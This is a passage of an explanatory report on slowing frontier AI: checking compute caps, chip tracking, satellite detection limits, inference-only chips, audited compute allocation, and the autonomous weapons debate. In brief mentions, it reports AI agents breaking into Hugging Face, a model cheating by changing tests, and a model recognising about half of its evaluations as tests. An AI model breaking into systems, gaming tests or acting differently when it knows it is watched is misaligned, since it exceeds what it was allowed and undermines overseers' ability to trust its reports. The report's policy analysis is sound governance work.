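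The trusted cluster is meant to solve the hardest part of checking a limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and guard the cluster's computers, so that it can trust the results. The inspected side would control the room around them, search everyone who leaves and limit how much data goes out. Both sides would also have to trust the meters and taps, which might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The two sides could agree on a simple public design, scan the devices before installing them and take a random sample apart.

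A list of data centers could also serve as a list of military targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. This precedent is encouraging, but the MIRI draft expressly allows strikes on a violator's hardware, which gives a country more reason to hesitate to declare its data centers.

Demanding more checks can also backfire. Shavit cites research on arms control suggesting that the strictest measures may make countries less willing to comply. He also says companies would accept a 1% increase in the cost of training much more easily than a 20% one.

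### Following new chips from the factory

The small number of suppliers that makes export controls possible would also help inspectors count new chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or less, the size used for efficient AI training. Under Shavit's plan, monitors would count the silicon wafers at each factory and follow them until workers had cut them up and packaged the chips. Each chip's identity number and owner would then go into an international directory. If chips disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and breakages, and the random inspections described above would show whether they still had the chips. (Location checks by signal delay could replace some of the visits.)

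Koopmanschap and Barten think that this kind of tracking, together with a ban on sales outside the system, would be technically sufficient today. Governments could halt production at any factory that refused inspection, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for advanced AI chips. With a lower cap, fewer stolen chips would be enough to break it, but the system would not be much weaker, because monitors track every chip.

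Export controls are a less encouraging precedent, since officials have often lost track of chips after the first sale. A treaty would have the advantage that buyers' governments would help look for missing chips. However, Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which is probably the hardest problem for a treaty between the two.

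Tracking new production also does not cover chips that companies bought before the treaty. Owners would have to declare those chips, and someone would have to look for any that went undeclared.

### Finding hidden clusters

Outsiders can locate part of the world's computing capacity from public sources. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to confirm the sites in its catalog of large data centers, which accounts for about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI's own estimate, given earlier, was 26% of computing capacity.

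Tracing chips to their owners works much better. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Inspectors would still need to find out where the chips are, but they could ask the known owners.

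Satellites are the main way to find a site without the country's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may fail below that. The figure comes from a single study by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who wrote software that recognizes data centers in satellite pictures. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. The largest of these used 3.2 megawatts, so the results don't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the method begins to work.

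Cooling gives a physical reason to expect a limit somewhere in this range. Large cooling towers become economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space. In the United States, just 3% of commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket, and ordinary air conditioning is enough for 100.

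Electricity records have a similar limit, and getting them requires the power company's help. AI chips in a training run draw power steadily, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls at night. A utility can easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could also come from a paper mill, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center. A 2023 study estimated that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers of that size worldwide, or 10,000 to 30,000 if the threshold is 0.1 megawatts. Combining power records with satellite pictures narrows the search, because a building that looks normal may use an unusual amount of electricity.

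Intelligence agencies may do better than this. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that they used only public research, and that inspectors might detect smaller sites with more effort. They are less confident about detecting deliberately hidden sites. They think hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

### What a missed cluster could train

The satellite limit means that inspectors could miss a cluster of nearly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of them would perform in a year:

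10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

This is about 130 times the MIRI cap and 13 times the cap proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues, but only an eighth of the 10^27 FLOP allowed in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. The time needed to reach each cap depends on the size of the cluster:

| H100s in the cluster | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
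|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |

Satellites could therefore support a cap of 10^27 FLOP fairly well, because any cluster that could exceed it within a few years would be large enough to see. They would be of little use for the MIRI cap, which 1,000 H100s could exceed in a month. The two proposals with higher caps also require a license from 10^25 FLOP, which a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass in a month, so satellites could help enforce their ban but not their licensing.

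Better algorithms would make detection harder over time. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate cited for the MIRI draft, a model that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years, few enough to fit in a building that looks ordinary in satellite images.

### Training spread over many sites

All these estimates assume that a forbidden run takes place in one building. Developers have usually trained models that way, but researchers are finding methods that need less communication between chips. Baker and colleagues describe training across many smaller clusters as increasingly successful. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each have as much computing power as the 10,000-chip cluster discussed above, and none would be easy to see from space. The slower connections between sites would make the run take longer than the table suggests.

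Scher and Thiergart conclude from this that inspectors should concentrate on tracking chips and treat the search for secret data centers as a supplement. A directory that follows each chip from the factory works as well for fifty small sites as for one large one. They add that a ban would encourage cheaters to spread out, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. The slow links between groups of chips would also help, because they would keep monitored chips from joining a run elsewhere.

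These measures would not cover chips that are already missing when a treaty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that a million are unaccounted for. If each is about as fast as an H100, 1% of them could exceed the MIRI cap in a few days or weeks, depending on how well they could work together. Finding the missing chips would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

Training over slow connections may eventually work on consumer graphics cards as well. Koopmanschap and Barten leave those cards out of their analysis. Shavit also leaves them out, because he considers it unacceptable for a government to police what people do on their own computers.

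## Two 2026 proposals to slow training while existing models keep running

A cap on training runs needs a treaty that neither the United States nor China is ready to sign. In 2026, people inside the AI companies began asking for less drastic measures. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. (The frontier means the most capable models, and automated development means AI systems doing AI research.) On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him the same day. Amodei's two main reasons, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*,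 were that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He wanted to slow progress rather than halt it, and proposed as a first step that independent evaluators work inside each company with about the same access as employees.

### Pauses the companies chose themselves

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning. It also held back its biggest training run for a few weeks, according to Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

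Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced in a second essay that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

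Outsiders would find it hard to confirm such a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock market listing. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the blogger accepts that the schedule changed in some way, but the company is still the only source for both dates.

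Competition also keeps voluntary pauses short. If OpenAI stops for a month, its rivals gain a month on it, and Rodriguez expects them to gain more than that once AI systems do most of the research. The companies could agree to slow down together, but American courts might treat that as an illegal deal between competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight believes the existing exemptions protect companies only partially and advises them to involve the government.

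Two plans published in the autumn would let outsiders check compliance. A "hardwired pause" relies on chip design, and "compute reallocation" relies on audited records of what each company's chips are doing.

### Chips that can run a model but not train one

More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper in early October. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. The pause would last about ten years, and people could keep using existing models during that time. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal in an interview with the magazine Nautilus. They also defended it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in an op-ed, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo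 de la IA*, which appeared in English in Mint.

A chip generating text only has to run tokens forward through the network. To train a model, it must also work backward through the network to calculate a correction for every weight, store the intermediate results this requires, and then overwrite the weights. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict operations that training needs. Designers could do this in several ways, some much harder to defeat than others.

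The mildest way is to build chips with plenty of memory and little arithmetic. According to Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, a standard AI chip uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity while it generates text. A rough calculation for the H100 shows why. It can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory, which at 8-bit precision is 3.35 trillion weights. For one user, it performs about two operations with each weight it reads:

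3.35 × 10^12 × 2 = 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP per second

That is about 0.3% of the chip's peak of 1,979 × 10^12. If the chip serves 20 users together, it uses each weight 20 times per reading and reaches about 7% of its peak. A chip with the same memory and a tenth of the arithmetic speed could therefore generate text for those users just as fast, but would train a model several times more slowly. It would also take longer to read long prompts, because a chip processes a prompt's tokens together, which takes much more arithmetic. An owner could make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, so this design makes training expensive but doesn't rule it out.

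A stricter chip would run only approved models. It could check a digital signature on the weights before loading them, much as Petrie's licensing scheme checks a license. Training changes the weights, so the new weights would not match the signature. But an owner who bypassed the check could load any weights.

The strictest chips have one model's weights built into their circuits. They can't be used for training because their weights can't be changed after manufacture. *Inference Blindness*, mtrajan's survey of nine chip startups, lists Taalas as a company that takes this approach. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chip company Cambricon, among others, proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025).

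For the same reason, if users find a dangerous flaw in the model, the owner can't retrain it and can only filter its inputs and outputs or scrap the chip. The model's knowledge would also become outdated over a ten-year pause, though users could put newer documents in their prompts. Such chips sell poorly now because developers replace their best models often. The op-ed in Mint argues that a pause would remove this problem, since newer models wouldn't replace the one on the chip for years.

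Regulators would also need new units for measuring compute. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that hardwired chips and other new designs have different bottlenecks, so a single trend line no longer describes the growth of compute. A hardwired chip could do the inference work of many H100s but be unusable for training.

### Replacing the chips the world already has

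Inference-only chips would take time to produce, and companies already own millions of chips that can train models. Under the plan, governments would first register nearly all of these chips and verify that their owners used them only for inference, with methods like those described in the previous section. Owners would then retire them as the new chips arrived. A country that later left the agreement would have few chips to train on and would have to start making them again. The authors hope this would make the pause last, because leaving would bring no quick advantage.

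Stopping production is probably the easiest part. Koopmanschap and Barten consider even a complete halt feasible because so few companies make the necessary parts and machines. The op-ed also names the German firm Zeiss, the only supplier of mirrors for ASML's best lithography machines. China comes closest to having a complete domestic supply chain, but Fithian says it can build only the second-best type of lithography machine and still needs foreign components.

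Fithian relies on paper trails to track existing chips. He expects a business that buys $10 million worth of computers to report them to the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. He also thinks a cheater would need too many chips to go unnoticed. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

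The paper trails would have to be very good, however, because registering 95% of the world's chips would not be enough by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, roughly 5% of the stock, to stay unaccounted for, and that is ten times the number Fithian gives for Astra. This doesn't mean that someone could train another Astra in secret, since the missing chips probably belong to many owners and a cluster of 100,000 is difficult to hide.

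Replacing the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would also be expensive, at about $600 billion if each new chip cost $30,000. Owners would spend part of that anyway, because they replace old chips every few years. Simpler chips might also be cheaper. According to the op-ed, the lack of new competitors could turn the companies that own today's best models into privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them.

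### Why the pause might or might not last a decade

Eichengreen and colleagues say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a model like Astra takes 100,000 chips today. The next table shows how many chips would produce the same result in the same time if efficiency triples each year, the rate cited for the MIRI draft, and if it rises by only 26% a year.

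| Years into the pause | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly | Chips needed if efficiency rises 26% yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 410 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 |

At the faster rate, a secret Astra-sized project would take a little over two years to drop below the roughly 10,000 chips that satellites can reliably detect. Inspectors would then depend almost entirely on having found the old chips. They could police a pause by satellite for the whole decade only if efficiency improved by about 26% a year or less.

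The rate of progress might well fall, since researchers discover better methods by running experiments, and a pause would take away most of the chips they use. Hidden chips would also wear out. But two chips after ten years is so few that even a halved rate of progress would cause trouble. The MIRI draft restricts research on efficient training for this reason. The op-ed instead suggests "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could train models openly on declared projects. These would keep useful science going but might also produce methods that help cheaters.

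The authors also argue from game theory that the United States and China would repeatedly have to choose whether to cheat, so each would weigh a quick gain against losing the whole agreement. The argument holds if each country expects to catch the other early and cares about the long run. The authors concede that politicians may be too impatient.

Fithian and Holliday assume that both governments already want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday thinks that political will may be the hardest part, but that more cyberattacks could change what politicians consider reasonable.

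### What inference can still do during a pause

Stopping training would not freeze AI's abilities. Extra inference can bring a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP up to frontier performance, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), and cheap inference chips would make this easier.

Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* points out that they make up much of the work and need little communication between servers. A developer could run the attempts on inference chips and adjust the weights on a smaller training cluster. But the attempts should come from a recent version of the model. Chips that had fixed weights or accepted only approved models couldn't load that version, so they would block most of this workaround. Chips that were only weak at arithmetic would not.

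Even a model running on a hardwired chip could generate synthetic data for training another model, or help researchers look for better training methods. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what people ask the models to do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers on all prompts and answers, but finds that this would give high confidence only if the classifiers covered nearly every relevant cluster, because inference takes so few chips. Such monitoring would also seriously intrude on users' privacy.

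Like the MIRI draft, *The Closing Window* (2026) leaves inference unrestricted only because existing models seem safe enough. If more dangerous models appeared, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters that could run them.

### Audited accounts of a company's compute

Changing the world's chips would take years. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes moving compute away from research on more capable models, starting in January 2027 with the chips that companies already have. The aim is to delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

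Each company would keep accounts of its computing and publish a summary:

1. Software logs every job on the company's chips. For each one, it records the chip-hours and, depending on the type of job, things like the user, the model, the data and whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". Work that makes models both more capable and safer counts as capabilities.
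4. The company estimates its idle capacity, which includes spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.
5. It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean illustrate this with a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and then cuts that to 19%. (The published shares don't quite add up to 100%, probably because of rounding.)

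| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company also trains on some of what its models produce for customers. Larsen and Dean count the compute used to produce that output toward capabilities, which brings the second total to 20%.

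The company would have more than two and a half times as much compute for customers as before, and at the moment it could probably sell much of it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies can't get enough chips, and Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites a 60% rise in H100 rental prices in one year. Prices would fall if every company did this at once, but companies would still find a slowdown easier to accept if they could earn revenue from their chips instead of switching them off.

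The auditor's first difficulty is that a company could leave some of its chips out of the log. The auditor would have to compare the log with purchase records, rental contracts and electricity use. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside the companies would be well placed to do this. AI Futures Project suggested in August, in a forerunner of this proposal, that protected interviews with whistleblowers might even be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh.

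### The estimate of a year's delay

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would reduce a company's research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute doubled every seven months, like the capacity of the world's largest data center, the company would regain its former research compute after about 2.1 doublings, or 15 months, which is close to the one-year estimate. A fixed cap on the share of compute therefore causes only a one-time delay, and lawmakers would have to keep lowering it to slow progress further.

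The estimate also assumes that an intelligence explosion would otherwise come soon, that a shortage of research compute would slow it, and that the companies would comply from the start. Fist and colleagues find evidence that AI research is moving toward full automation, but they are less sure how much that would speed up progress.

The August proposal says that a fixed share slows progress mostly while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is worth less. AI Futures Project would prefer to slow down later, when AI systems could help with safety research. One of its alternatives is to bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, which would have more effect once AI did most of that research.

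The Institute for Progress proposes a more cautious version, which would move resources only if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk. A company would give up nothing until then, but someone would have to recognize the threshold in time. Rodriguez doubts that current tests can detect it, since Astra identified about half of them as tests.

Larsen and Dean themselves say a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use the year to prepare a lasting regime, such as MIRI's treaty or their group's own "Plan A". Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and accept inspections, and either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends this by comparing it to the rules for drugs like Xanax. The comparison fits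 the paperwork but not the power to halt chips, since pharmacies don't have to let a rival government shut them down.

### Sorting capabilities research from safety research

The proposal is weakest at the third step, where someone decides what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition and many edge cases.

Training a model to fix code instead of cheating by changing the tests makes it more honest and also a better programmer. Developers can also use a test of whether a model can do dangerous biology to decide which skills to improve. Under the broad definition, the honesty training is capabilities research and the biology test may be. Most safety research would then compete with ordinary development for the same 15% if the auditor applied the definition strictly, but relaxing it would give companies a strong incentive to relabel development as safety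 research.

Small errors would matter because the cap is low. In the illustration, other research gets 11% of compute. If half of that were actually capabilities research, the true share of compute going to capabilities would rise from 19% to 24.5%, an increase of more than a quarter. In the August proposal, the company gives 25% of its compute to safety and 5% to capabilities, and AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

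That proposal therefore had auditors check whether the company published its safety work, including most of the code, so that they didn't have to judge whether the work was safety or capabilities research. If a company used this compute for capabilities research, it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would get the results for free. However, companies would avoid using their best methods in work they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real models. AI Futures Project suggests allowing some exceptions and starting with only 5% of compute.

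A company could also get around the cap by serving a friendly firm, counting the compute as inference for customers, and buying back the output as training data. The August proposal would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Auditors could check contracts and training records for violations, which seems easier than judging the purpose of an experiment.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a cap on all research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a separate cap on single training runs in case companies evade the first two. The cap on single runs would be a useful addition to Larsen and Dean's plan, because a large training run is easier to recognize than a safety experiment.

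Neither form of slowdown would necessarily let China take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to copy. Each improvement also takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that compute limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The remaining lead would be small if the delay were a year, and keeping it depends on China staying short of chips.

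### Local bans on new data centers

Some local governments in the United States have paused data center construction, mostly because of electricity demand. Unlike the plans above, these pauses are already in force, and some people who worry about AI hope they will also slow training.

Local bans on new data centers can slow the growth of compute. Hindustan Times reports that regulation and political opposition are holding up construction during a severe shortage. But a local ban doesn't affect existing data centers, and a developer can often build in another county, state or country. Opponents are also challenging the bans in court as unconstitutional, according to an August report listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*.

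A shortage of data centers would not necessarily reduce training, because companies decide how to use the compute they have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that developers could keep increasing the compute for their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their total compute, even if that total grew more slowly. A complete halt to building would have an effect sooner, but a company in a race might still cut service to customers or raise prices before it cut training, the reverse of what Larsen and Dean want. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* rejects data center bans as a main tool for slowing AI, and Fist and colleagues consider broad bans a poorly reasoned response to public anger about AI.

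The effect might also fade after a ban ended. If factories kept making chips during the ban, companies could quickly install them afterward and catch up. They might not catch up completely, because a slower industry would have less money and fewer researchers. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that AI progress itself attracts both. A hardwired pause would avoid most of this problem because no stock of training chips would build up. Local bans could help such a pause by leaving fewer training chips to replace.

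## The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people, and its critics

Limits on compute clusters would hardly affect autonomous weapons, which run on small onboard chips. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, give the example of the V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its computer performs 100 trillion operations per second. They put the 2023 American export limit at 48 times that speed, but the limit was 4,800 TPP, a unit that multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation. At 8 bits, the drone's computer has about 800 TPP, a sixth of the limit.

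Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute co-founder who later proposed one of the compute caps, argued for rules on the weapons themselves in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He would first prohibit lethal weapons that target people, especially small drones. He worries less about weapons that attack crewed vehicles and bases, because their targets are more likely to be military, and he would generally allow automatic defenses against missiles. He would have governments negotiate over the types in between and agree on rules for whatever stayed legal, such as tracking and human control.

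Kyle Bogosian, who has served in an artillery unit, had already argued against a ban in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) and in *On AI weapons* (2019), which he published as "kbog". He then answered Aguirre point by point in the comment thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*.

### A rehearsal for governing general AI

Aguirre first argues that a treaty on autonomous weapons would help governments prepare to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Governing AGI will probably require rival powers to agree on something with great military value, and he doubts that they could develop the necessary institutions quickly. Existing AI governance bodies tend to leave out military questions because agreement is easier without them. A weapons treaty would give governments experience with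 those questions.

He sees parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both invite a race in which each side neglects safety for fear of coming second, and people may be unable to predict or control either. Both are dangerous at first because they work badly, and later because they work well. In 2020 he also thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to achieve a first success. Few companies made money from them, and in a survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed their use and 22% supported it.

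Bogosian expected agreement on civilian AI or supercomputers to be easier to reach, and predicted that autonomous weapons would become harder to regulate as they became more useful in battle. Aguirre replied that a precedent is valuable only if it concerns something militaries care about. So far, Bogosian's prediction has held up better than Aguirre's hope for an easy success. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* reports that the American military now has an Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in April 2026.

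Another reader pointed out that rivals may fail to cooperate even when they all know they would be better off doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and Aguirre agreed. A treaty therefore needs a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can check a compute cap by counting scarce chips, but drones use common ones. Negotiating a weapons ban would therefore teach diplomats how to bargain over military AI, but little about how to verify a limit on training.

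Bogosian also thinks a ban would deprive engineers of practice in building safe systems. Armies need reliable equipment, and ethics panels and international watchdogs would examine a machine that kills people more closely than almost any other. Engineers could then use the safety methods they developed elsewhere. Aguirre answers that they could get this practice from weapons that stay legal, such as missile defenses and nonlethal systems. That seems right for the narrow ban he proposes, though a ban on all autonomous weapons would remove more of that practice. Bogosian also assumes that armies will insist on high standards, which is less likely if they are rushing to match an enemy.

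### Small drones as weapons of mass destruction

Aguirre's second argument is that some anti-personnel weapons would be weapons of mass destruction. He has in mind "slaughterbots", tiny drones that each carry a bullet or small explosive and the kind of electronics found in a smartphone. The Future of Life Institute made them famous in a 2017 film. He uses "weapon of mass destruction" for any weapon with which one person can kill many others without an army or much other support. With guns, tanks and aircraft, by contrast, deaths grow roughly in line with the number of people fighting.

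He assumes that a drone would cost $100 in mass production, that half of them would kill someone, and that delivery would double the cost:

cost per death = $100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400

Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones and $40 million, or $400 per death. For comparison, he cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. Each warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. At $80 million, the bomb would also cost $400 per death.

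The war in Ukraine provides a partial test of the price:

| Estimate | Cost per soldier | Cost for 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's assumption, 2020 | $400 | $40 million |
| Ukraine's drone commander, average over the year to June 2026 | $918 | $92 million |
| Ukraine's mission-tracking system, June 2026 | $3,032 | $303 million |

The commander, Robert Brovdi, gave his figure to Reuters, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026). The higher figure, from Euromaidan Press' *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000*, is the cost of "hitting" a soldier, who might survive. Both figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in showing that drones are good value. *Scaling to autonomous war drones* puts the cost at about $1,650 in 2024 and $878 to $1,000 in 2026. If that trend continued, the cost would fall to $270–$400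 by 2030, but the article calls this an aggressive scenario because armies adapt with jamming, nets and dispersal.

Aguirre's price was too low for 2026, but his conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even at $3,032, killing 100,000 people would cost about as much as an expensive warhead. His assumption that the weapons are autonomous matters more. According to Just Security, an online journal on security law, the attack drones that Ukraine makes by the million cost $300 to $400 each and have a human operator who steers by video. An attacker with 200,000 of them would need a very large number of pilots, so by Aguirre's own definition they are not weapons of mass destruction. The Ukrainian figures are evidence that small drones can kill cheaply, but not that one person could launch such an attack.

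If only one drone in twenty killed someone, the cost would rise to $4,000 per death and the attacker would need two million drones. Aguirre thinks the weapons for 100,000 deaths could fit into a 40-foot shipping container. Such a container holds about 67 cubic meters, which leaves each of 200,000 drones a third of a liter, about the volume of a soft-drink can.

Bogosian doubts that drones this small could carry out such an attack. He wrote that a $100 microdrone in 2020 had a range of around 100 meters, while consumer drones that could fly 1 to 8 km cost several hundred to several thousand dollars. At 20 km/h, a swarm released from one container would need half an hour to reach people 10 km away. The explosions would raise the alarm, and most people would already be in buildings or vehicles. Releasing the drones from many places would solve the distance problem but make the attack harder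 to organize. He also expects defenses to improve along with the drones, and thinks no terrorist group could order hundreds of thousands of killing machines.

Aguirre calls this speculative because it assumes that attackers improve slowly while every vulnerable place gets defenses. Allowing the weapons would also mean paying for those defenses. But he agrees that the main danger of attacks that kill more than 1,000 people comes from smaller states, which could make or buy the drones. Some drones might later reach terrorists, as other weapons have.

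A state could make enough drones. Ukraine made about 3 million piloted attack drones in 2025, so 200,000 would be less than a month's output. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a government attacking a poorly defended city, provided the drones can find people without pilots, but weak for a terrorist group. On much smaller attacks, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, cites a 75% forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that autonomous weapons will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035.

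Unlike a nuclear bomb, a swarm could spare buildings and select its victims. Aguirre grants that a responsible army could use this to attack only soldiers and never children or the wounded. But someone could also target people by ethnicity, language or clothing, and an invader might find the weapon attractive because it leaves the territory intact. He concludes that governments would be more willing to use it than other weapons of mass destruction. Bogosian replies that national interests decide whether countries go to war, and that history doesn't show that more precise weapons make them much more willing to fight. His reply addresses wars between states better than massacres, where the attacker may want to kill a whole group.

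### The expected cost of a higher risk of nuclear war

Aguirre's third argument is that autonomous weapons make war more likely, because an attacker who uses them risks fewer soldiers and may be harder to identify. He worries most about autonomous weapons fighting each other. A commander wants to know what his weapon will do, but an enemy who can predict it can defeat it. Both sides therefore have reason to build weapons that improvise and that react faster than the other side's. Such weapons could start an unforeseen battle too quickly for anyone to stop it.

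To show what is at stake, he supposes that this raises the risk of nuclear war by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%. The estimates he cites for a nuclear war between major powers in the next few decades range from 0.5% to 20%, and he assumes that it would kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year:

extra expected deaths = chance of war × 10% × deaths in the war

low: 0.005 × 0.1 × 1 billion = 500,000

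high: 0.2 × 0.1 × 7 billion = 140 million

(Aguirre rounds the second figure to 150 million.) But replacing soldiers with machines could save lives. Bogosian notes that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years. The last column below shows how small a rise in nuclear risk would cancel that gain.

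| Assumptions about nuclear war | Extra deaths if the risk rises by 10% | Rise in risk that cancels 650,000 saved lives |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.5% chance, 1 billion deaths | 500,000 | 13% |
| Middle: 10% chance, 4 billion deaths | 40 million | 0.16% |
| High: 20% chance, 7 billion deaths | 140 million | 0.05% |

Except on the lowest assumptions, a tiny increase in nuclear risk outweighs the lives of all the soldiers saved. Bogosian, who calculated the middle estimate of 40 million, conceded that the risk of nuclear escalation matters much more than some of the direct effects he discussed, but he considers a 10% rise too pessimistic.

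Aguirre also has a version for a single war. Suppose N soldiers would die in it, a nuclear war would kill M people, and automation raises the chance of escalation from P₁ to P₂. Replacing the soldiers costs lives on average if:

(P₂ − P₁) × M > N

He takes N to be tens of thousands at most, which is too low for a large war. Brovdi claimed that drones alone killed more than 50,900 Russian soldiers in the first five months of 2026, according to Charter 97's *How Much Does It Cost Ukraine To Eliminate A Single Russian Occupier?* (2026). But even if 500,000 soldiers died, raising the chance of a nuclear war that kills 4 billion people by one in 8,000 would be enough to add the same number of expected deaths.

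The weak point in both calculations is the assumption that autonomous weapons make nuclear war more likely. Aguirre gives reasons to expect this, but his 10% figure is only an illustration. If the weapons made nuclear war 10% less likely, the same arithmetic would count just as heavily in their favor.

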